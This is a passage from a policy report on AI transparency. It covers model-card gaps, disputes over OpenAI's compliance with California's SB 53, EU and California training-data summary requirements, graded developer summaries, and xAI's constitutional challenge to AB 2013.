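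A model card may cover safety only superficially or not at all. Mamirov and colleagues rated their 100 Hugging Face cards by whether they covered each subject in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety testing and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. Interpretability is the only safety subject for which they give a rate below 50%, although they describe safety subjects as often falling below that level.

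Chae and colleagues found safety fields in 376 of their 500 cards, or 75.2%. They searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so a card with only a warning about possible harmful content could count as much as one with test results. Information security keywords appeared for 288 models and harmful bias keywords for 183.

Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how full models' safety documentation was. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Users evidently weren't choosing models for their safety documentation, so improving it would have gained a developer few downloads.

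### Late and missing documents

A document can also arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to use a model, or never be published. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late that year with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing them. It also reports that Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

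Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a similar delay with a new frontier model could break the law. It is hard to tell whether the law has changed behaviour, because there is no systematic study of compliance. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats California's implementation as still at an early stage.

The two best-documented disputes so far are about what a developer promised, not about a missing model card. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's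 wording was "ambiguous".

The second accusation concerns the documents themselves. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the company committed to giving each new model a tier in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

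OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Its cards assess models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and which it used to rate Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the cards leave out one of the four promised subjects entirely. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but whether their absence breaks SB 53 is a legal question, and the Midas Project has only alleged that it does.

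SB 53 has also done little to make the documents comparable. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) looks at a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. The companies often ran different tests, and even on the same benchmark they could use different versions, tools or settings. The law does not cover training data or compute, which were among the largest gaps in the Stanford index.

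### Why developers leave things out

Companies mostly cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact compute and parameter figures, combined with a description of the architecture and data, could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its methods. The pattern of disclosure is consistent with this reason, since the developers of the models that outsiders believe used the most compute disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer, which do disclose their compute, spent only about $10 million and $7–8 million on their models and probably had less to protect.

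Competition can also encourage disclosure when customers want it. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 on the index, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

Developers face copyright suits over training data, which helps explain why they disclose so little about it. Publishing risks could also help a customer who later sues over harm. By contrast, every company publishes its terms of use, which can help it in court. But fear of lawsuits doesn't obviously explain why companies say so little about compute, so it can be only part of the reason for these omissions.

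Cost matters more for small developers. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that many small developers on sites like Hugging Face lack the staff to maintain careful documentation, and it tests language models for writing cards automatically. The three drafting models agreed closely on ethical considerations, mainly because the source documents contained so little about them. Automated tools can gather scattered facts but cannot report the results of tests that nobody ran. Cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies, since AI21 Labs, a start-up, scored 25 points higher than Google.

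Until 2026, developers also faced no penalty for most of these omissions. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they would do so. Public pressure still had some effect. In response to questions for the index, eight of the 13 companies it covered described their security measures.

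Early signs suggest that legal rules change what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the EU's Code of Practice listed it as a systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code (including xAI, which signed only part of it) scored 11 points higher on the index than those that did not. This is weak evidence, because the Code appeared midway through the scoring and the gap shrinks to about four points without IBM. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, signed the whole Code and scored 18.

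The penalties now in force may be too small to change much by themselves. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A public accusation of breaking the law may worry such a company more than the fine.

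## What training-data rules ask for and what developers publish

Developers scored lowest on training data in the Stanford index. SB 53 does not cover it, but the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 do. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a fixed template. AB 2013 lists twelve topics that developers of generative AI must cover, but sets no format.

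### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. Developers can leave out documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. Developers must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on their own website and wherever else they distribute the model.

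The first part of the template covers general information. The developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date it last collected data, and describes the languages covered. It also ticks one of three size ranges for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
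| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The ranges are too wide to distinguish most models. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of published summaries, compared 11 entries and found six in the largest text range, five in the middle and none in the smallest. xAI's Grok 4.5 was in the same range as an open model with only three billion parameters.

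In the second part, the developer describes its data by source:

- **Public datasets** are collections that anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each "large" one, and describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text or images, that the developer used.
- **Private datasets** need less detail. If the data came under a commercial licence from rightsholders, the developer only has to say so and tick the kinds of data. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
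- **Scraped data** is what the developer collected from the web itself, using an automated program called a crawler. The developer must name the crawler, describe how it behaves at obstacles such as paywalls, and give the dates of collection. It must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
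- **User data** includes people's conversations with the developer's models and data from its other services, such as email or social media.
- **Synthetic data** comes from other AI models, which the developer must name if they are on the market.
- **Other data** includes material the developer digitised itself and examples it paid people to write.

Under the 3% rule, developers can leave very large collections unnamed. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. It could leave out the name of a 200-billion-token collection, which could hold about 1.5 million books at roughly 130,000 tokens each.

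The domain list favours large sites in the same way. A large company that scraped a million domains would name 100,000 of them, and a small company would name 1,000. An illustrator's portfolio site would probably not be on either list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies could not tell whether to calculate the top 10% separately for each kind of data or for all of it together. If a developer ranked all its domains together by file size, video sites could push newspapers off the list, because video files are much larger than text.

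The third part covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy material for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the developer must explain how it detects and respects opt-outs. It must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or automated classifiers.

A developer does not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, the individual works or the companies that licensed data to it. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular book or picture.

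Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. They may leave out information that they no longer have or could retrieve only with disproportionate effort, but they must explain why it is missing. A developer that trains a model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

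### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a system. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the topics, which come to twelve:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points
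5. whether the datasets include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
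11. when it first used the data
12. whether it used synthetic data

The law applies to companies of any size and to both free and paid systems, with no general exemption for open-weight models. The first summaries were due on 1 January 2026 and had to cover releases going back to 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2025) considered assembling comprehensive records of the datasets one of the hardest parts of complying.

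AB 2013 also covers companies that substantially modify a system, for example through fine-tuning that materially changes how it performs. A small company could therefore have to publish a summary under the California law for a modification far below the EU's indicative threshold of a third of the original training compute. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

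| | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Generative AI of any size |
| Older systems | Due by August 2027 | Due since January 2026, for releases since 2022 |
| Format | Compulsory template | Developer's choice |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each kind | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred |
| Names of datasets | Public datasets above 3%, and publicly known private ones | Sources or owners, with no stated level of detail |
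| Scraped websites | Crawler's name and top 10% of domains | No separate topic |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what kind | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used conversations or data from other services | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market | Whether the developer used any |
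| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
| Illegal content | General description of how the developer removed it | No topic |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the statute; other state law may apply |

California's law covers more developers, but the EU requires more specific disclosures. A developer could satisfy a lenient reading of California's "sources or owners" requirement with a phrase such as "publicly available data", whereas the EU template requires domain names. xAI's lawsuit against California concerns, among other issues, how much detail the state can demand. The lawsuit has not suspended the law.

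### How many developers have published a summary

For months after the EU duty took effect in August 2025, the leading developers published no training-data summaries using the EU template. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, developers' legal pages and model download pages. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them.

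By mid-January 2026, researchers had found five documents. Four were training-data summaries from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. The fifth, a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but had a different title, and the researchers were not sure that Microsoft intended it as a legal summary. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* appeared in Tech Policy Press in March.

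The number of published summaries then grew quickly. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, reported 39 summaries. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. The prospect of fines probably explains much of this growth, since several of the largest developers waited until enforcement was close. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary that the researchers could find, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

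The total of 80 overstates progress on new models because several of the 20 summaries Microsoft published are for old models in its Phi series, which did not need summaries until August 2027.

The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none, up from 20 in August. Google developed 14 of them, Anthropic six, and OpenAI and IBM four each. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the Stanford index, but the tracker has no summary from either. A company can apparently be open about its data in general and still not publish the required summary, or publish it where it is hard to find.

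The researchers call the list of missing summaries preliminary, and it depends partly on how one counts models. They found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built both on the same base, it might not need a full summary for each. The European Commission allows one summary to cover several models with identical content, as long as the developer names each model. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra applies to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a reader can't tell which later models it covers.

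Finding the documents took a lot of manual work. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* include a central EU portal for all the summaries, which would also make missing ones obvious.

### How the researchers grade the summaries

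Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on transparency and usefulness. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether readers can find the information, understand it and act on it, for example to enforce their copyright.

The grades are based on 242 questions, called metrics, about the document and the template's sections. For example, the developer's name and its contact details are separate metrics. An evaluator scores each metric 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one or 0 for an insufficient one, and gives more weight to important metrics. A second person checks the scores. The researchers then combine them into two percentages and convert these to letters from A+ to F.

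| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
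| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only six of the 64 graded summaries have an A or A+ for transparency. All six come from European organisations, and none from a developer of the most capable models. Pleias, a French start-up, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, both got top marks for usefulness, so filling in the template well does not require a large company's resources.

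AI Accountability Lab's evaluation *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI 68% for transparency (a C+) and 48% for usefulness (a D+). OpenAI did well on synthetic data, with 93% for transparency and 71% for usefulness. On public datasets it scored only 50% and 8%, because the only one it named was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On scraped data it scored 73% and 24%, largely because it did not list the domains.

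SpeakLeash's summary was more informative than it was easy to use, scoring 88% for transparency and 71% for usefulness. Its section on scraped data scored lowest for usefulness, at 51%. In its Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered the question about public data only by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The researchers devised this method themselves, and the grades have no legal force. They count the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward developers that volunteer more. A developer that did everything the law requires could therefore still lose points. They also leave out questions that don't apply. Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections, partly because it trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

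The evaluators also can't compare a summary with the training data. GPT-5.5's summary lost points for correctness mostly because of imprecise or wrongly formatted dates and a missing link. A false summary could therefore get a high grade if its author filled it in carefully.

Even so, the main failings the researchers reported in August do not depend on how they weighted the scores. No developer had named the sites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name.

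### Reading OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published a summary under each law. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's generative AI systems. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the EU template, runs to seven pages, and covers a single model and its later releases.

Goodwin (2026) found that the California summary touches on all twelve topics, and expected many other developers to use it and Anthropic's more structured document as guides. A more structured document is not necessarily more informative. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics under numbered headings, but under "Sources and Owners of Datasets" it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

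The dates in OpenAI's two documents are hard to reconcile. In the California summary, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary it says its own crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date probably refers to web archives that someone else collected, which belong in a different section of the template.

The EU summary is also confusing about users' conversations. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with "the AI model", and "Yes" when asked the same about its other products. It then explained that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to train the model. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean Astra itself, which it had not yet released. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI had not used any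 conversations.

An illustrator would learn from the California summary that OpenAI trains on images and that some of its data may be under copyright. The EU summary adds that Astra's training data included more than a billion images from public sources, partners and other AI models. It describes them as showing "natural scenes, objects, people, and diagrams", and does not mention artworks. It also names the crawler, GPTBot, which an illustrator can block from a personal website through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. This does not protect copies on other people's sites. Neither document would tell the illustrator whether OpenAI had used a particular drawing, and the EU summary mentions no way to ask.

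The names of the image datasets might have given the illustrator a better lead, but OpenAI did not provide any. It ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named only Common Crawl, for text. If OpenAI used 33 or fewer public image datasets, at least one made up more than 3% of the total, and the template's 3% rule required OpenAI to name it. The list can be complete only if OpenAI used at least 34, which it may have done.

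An illustrator would learn slightly more from the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published by SpacexAI (formerly xAI). It lists "certain visual art works" and images from the social network X among the training data, and says the company does not train on X data from users who have opted out. Someone who posts drawings on X therefore has a specific reason for concern and can opt out. But the summary names no public datasets, even for text.

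A **publisher** would find no names of websites or licensing partners in OpenAI's California summary. The EU template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI's EU summary gives only kinds of site, such as technical repositories, government resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". News sites are not listed, though "general-interest sites" could include them. For the question of whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added an "Other" box to the template's "Yes" and "No" and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

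The publisher can still follow up two leads from the EU summary. OpenAI publishes GPTBot's identifiers and internet addresses, so the publisher can search its server records for visits. It can also look for its pages in Common Crawl, but without knowing which version OpenAI used, it can't tell whether that copy included them or whether they survived OpenAI's filtering. OpenAI says it also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets where it can, so blocking the crawler may also limit future use of archived copies. For pirated books, OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when deciding what to exclude, but doesn't commit to excluding every site on the list.

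A safety researcher would learn from the California summary that OpenAI used synthetic data, and from the EU summary that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the models that generated it. If one of those models had a known fault, the researcher would have a reason to look for it in Astra. But OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models, which it does not name. It describes what such models do in almost the same words as xAI, and the two companies use an identical sentence about the languages in their data, so readers learn little about either company's model from these descriptions.

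The size ranges are not much help in estimating training compute. OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" and did not give the number of parameters. Even if researchers knew that the model used 100 billion parameters per token, they could use the usual formula to conclude only that training took more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the true figure could be many times higher. The summary also gives no information about overlap between the training data and test questions.

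The template's questions about filtering cover only illegal content. Text that could help someone make a biological weapon, such as a published paper on how a virus spreads, may be legal. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's data for "quality and safety" but does not say whether it removed such papers, and the template does not require it to say.

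## The case for and against disclosing training data

The benefits and drawbacks of disclosing training data depend on how much detail a developer gives. Saying that a model learned from "publicly available data" reveals nothing a rival could use, but it helps almost nobody else either. A complete list of sources would help authors and researchers, and might also help rivals. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI's summaries would disappoint most authors who read them, and that xAI went to court to avoid having to write a fuller one.

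### What disclosure could achieve

Copyright holders complain that they can't demand payment for copying they can't see. Sometimes a model's output is enough to show copying. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, citing near-verbatim excerpts of its articles that a chatbot had produced. But a model can learn from an illustrator's drawings without reproducing any of them closely enough to prove that it was trained on them.

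Even a lawsuit may not establish what training data a developer used, though plaintiffs have far stronger means of getting answers than readers of a public summary. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only those nine. This was a doubt expressed at a hearing, not a finding.

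Proof of copying also does not establish infringement by itself. In the United States the copying may be fair use, an exception to copyright, and in the EU it may fall under the exception for text and data mining.

People whose personal data ends up in a model have a similar problem. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a court brief supporting California's AB 2013, points out that training data often includes personal information and that users can sometimes get a model to repeat it, even a private phone number. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. For a model trained on much of the web, the answer will almost always be yes, so someone who once described an illness on a forum still won't know whether the developer used that post.

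The nonprofit also argues that buyers need to know about the data to judge bias, which here means data that doesn't represent the cases a model will be used on. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will do badly at weekends, and a model that reads medical scans may miss disease in younger patients if it was trained only on scans of older ones. xAI replies that buyers care how a model performs, so test results are more useful to them than a description of its data. This is partly right, since the smile detector's developers found its errors by testing. But nobody can test everything, and a hospital that knew the scans came from older patients would know to test the model on younger ones first. The nonprofit's argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, because gaps in trillions of tokens are hard to spot from a short description.

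Anyone comparing benchmark scores needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data. No company in the 2025 Stanford index reported this, and neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires it. A developer could search its training data for each test's questions and publish the share it found. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, and the objections to longer lists of sources barely apply, because the result would reveal almost nothing about where the data came from.

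Safety researchers want to know what hazardous material a model has learned from. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is "probably the best safeguard" against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. The group doesn't back up that ranking. Removal is clearly attractive for open-weight models, though, because users can train away a model's refusals but have to find missing material before they can add it. AB 2013 would help only a little, because it doesn't require developers to say which dangerous subjects they removed.

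The best evidence that openness can make data safer comes from an image dataset. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of almost six billion links to images, which he could examine only because it was public. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it and later released a cleaned version.

### What disclosure could cost

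Developers mainly object that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI's complaint, quoted in IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that rivals who learned which sources xAI used would obtain the ones they lacked. The motion says the size of each dataset would also show rivals where their own data fell short, and the cleaning methods would show them what xAI had found to work.

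This argument is more convincing for some facts than for others. xAI names Justia and the Government Publishing Office as less obvious sources of legal text, but both are well-known public websites. Its other example, a private collection of legal briefs, would be much more valuable to a rival. The proportions of a developer's data mixture probably deserve protection too, since finding good ones takes expensive experiments. OpenAI published the whole mixture for GPT-3 in 2020 and remained a leading developer, but it had fewer serious competitors then.

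Developers also fear that listing their sources will bring lawsuits, and Meta's experience supports that fear. Its report on the first Llama model named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, and the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors cited this when they sued the company in 2023. To the authors, this was disclosure working as it should. The suit may be part of the reason Meta had stopped publishing such a list by Llama 3.1. The episode also suggests that voluntary disclosure tends to shrink because companies that are open about their data get sued while their secretive rivals do not. Requiring every developer to disclose would remove some of that disadvantage.

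Scale alone doesn't rule out a complete list of the web addresses that training data came from, since LAION-5B was itself a list of billions of web addresses. A complete list of copyrighted works and their owners would be harder to compile, because copyright arises without registration and a single web page may contain text, photographs and comments that belong to dozens of people.

There is little evidence on how much disclosure would cost developers. xAI says it would have to spend substantial time and resources gathering records for every model since 2022, and that older models would require more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that xAI never specifies the burden, and notes that the company was recently valued at $250 billion. Smaller developers can write good summaries, as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative did under the EU rules. A start-up that kept poor records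 in 2022 would find it harder, and one that published an honest list could be sued and might not be able to afford even a single lawsuit.

Disclosure can also lead people to harmful material. Anyone who downloaded LAION-5B before its withdrawal had links to abuse images. A list of the virology papers that a developer had removed as too dangerous would help someone planning an attack find them. A developer can avoid this by naming the subjects it filtered, rather than the papers, and reporting how well the filter worked.

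### xAI's three claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a general disclosure which, it says, reveals no trade secrets. On 16 January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

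xAI's first claim was that AB 2013 takes its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that publication destroys a trade secret entirely, that California offers no compensation, and that it had begun investing in its data in early 2023, before the bill was introduced. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that applying the law to earlier models could strengthen this claim. This argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released after Newsom had signed the law.

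xAI's second claim was that California is compelling it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, but how strictly courts protect that right depends on the kind of speech. Much of the case is about which of three tests the court should use.

| Test | What it requires of a disclosure law | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling state interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI |
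| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, with no more disclosure than necessary | The district court |
| The *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

xAI argued for strict scrutiny partly because AB 2013 exempts security, aircraft and defence systems, which it described as favouring some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj finds this weak, since an exemption for defence software doesn't obviously favour anyone's opinions. xAI also said that California wanted to expose data it considered biased and so influence what Grok says. The statute doesn't mention bias.

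Finally, xAI claimed that the law is too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages. This is a fair complaint about the drafting. Sokhansanj noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how much detail was enough.

### Why the court refused an injunction

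Judge Jesus Bernal turned down xAI's request on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue, reasoning that the company had disclosed as little as it could and that California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

On the property claim, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try to prove the claim with specific evidence later in the case.

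xAI came closest to winning on its free speech claim. Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly, which would normally call for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that it probably is commercial, because the information helps people choose between competing models. He then preferred intermediate scrutiny to the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces part of this reasoning. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he thought there was too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

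He was less sympathetic to xAI's vagueness argument. The company had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March. In its opening brief, filed in May, it argued that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, and that a page about training data proposes nothing. It also said it had no economic reason to publish the information, and that the law served "mere consumer curiosity". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either, and courts still treat such warnings as commercial speech.

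California filed its brief on 15 July. According to Popular AI, the state argues that training-data summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also says that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not yet named a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a less strict legal test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. xAI replied in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

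California can defend the law more easily if a summary has to reveal little, but such a summary also does less for the illustrators and publishers who wanted the law. xAI must argue that the law demands far more than OpenAI and Anthropic have published, which is difficult because California has taken no action against either company.

The two sides also disagree about *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on a law that requires drug manufacturers to report information to a state agency. xAI says the decision doesn't apply because those companies report their information to the government, while AB 2013 requires developers to publish theirs. xAI's opponents say the court's reasoning about commercial speech covers both. The difference seems to matter more for the property claim, because the agency in *Stolfi* withholds confidential trade secrets before publishing and AB 2013 has no such step.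 In a separate brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued against a Ninth Circuit ruling that went against the drug industry, apparently *Stolfi*.

When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for the state because almost any fact about a product might be useful to some buyer. The *Zauderer* test sets limits, but a summary of data sources is well within them unless xAI can show a real burden.

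The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional claims will remain open whoever wins.

The judges' reasoning could still affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts are concerned a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds would endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even if the court applied only intermediate scrutiny, companies would have a stronger basis for challenging those laws. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to them. Supporters of the challenged law told Transformer that they expected California to win.

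### The climate ruling

Nine days before the argument in xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court declined to block the requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they use. But it held that the First Amendment probably bars California from requiring companies to report indirect emissions from sources they don't own or control, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk.

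The ruling doesn't settle xAI's case, but it shows that the court is willing to uphold one part of a disclosure law and reject another. It upheld duties that involve facts about a company's own activities and rejected those that involve other companies' emissions or a judgement about the future. If that difference explains the result, most of AB 2013 looks fairly safe, because a developer knows when it collected its data and whether it paid for a licence. The requirement to explain how the data serves the system's purpose looks more vulnerable to challenge. California can also argue that a training-data summary describes a particular product that people are deciding whether to use, an argument that fits the climate laws less well.

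### Between secrecy and a full list

The law could give some people more information about training data than others. Courts already do this in copyright cases, where a protective order can let the other side's lawyers examine training data if they keep it confidential. xAI cites such orders as proof that the data is secret. They also show that a company can disclose secret data to a few people without giving up its secrecy.

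| Design | Who learns what | Objections it meets | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone learns the broad sources | Trade secrets, impossible lists, harmful material | Questions about a particular work or person |
| Answers to rights holders | Owners learn about their own works | Harmful material, and most of the trade-secret problem | Lawsuits, and the cost to small developers |
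| Confidential access for regulators | Officials see detailed records | Trade secrets, harmful material, most lawsuits | The public must trust the regulator |
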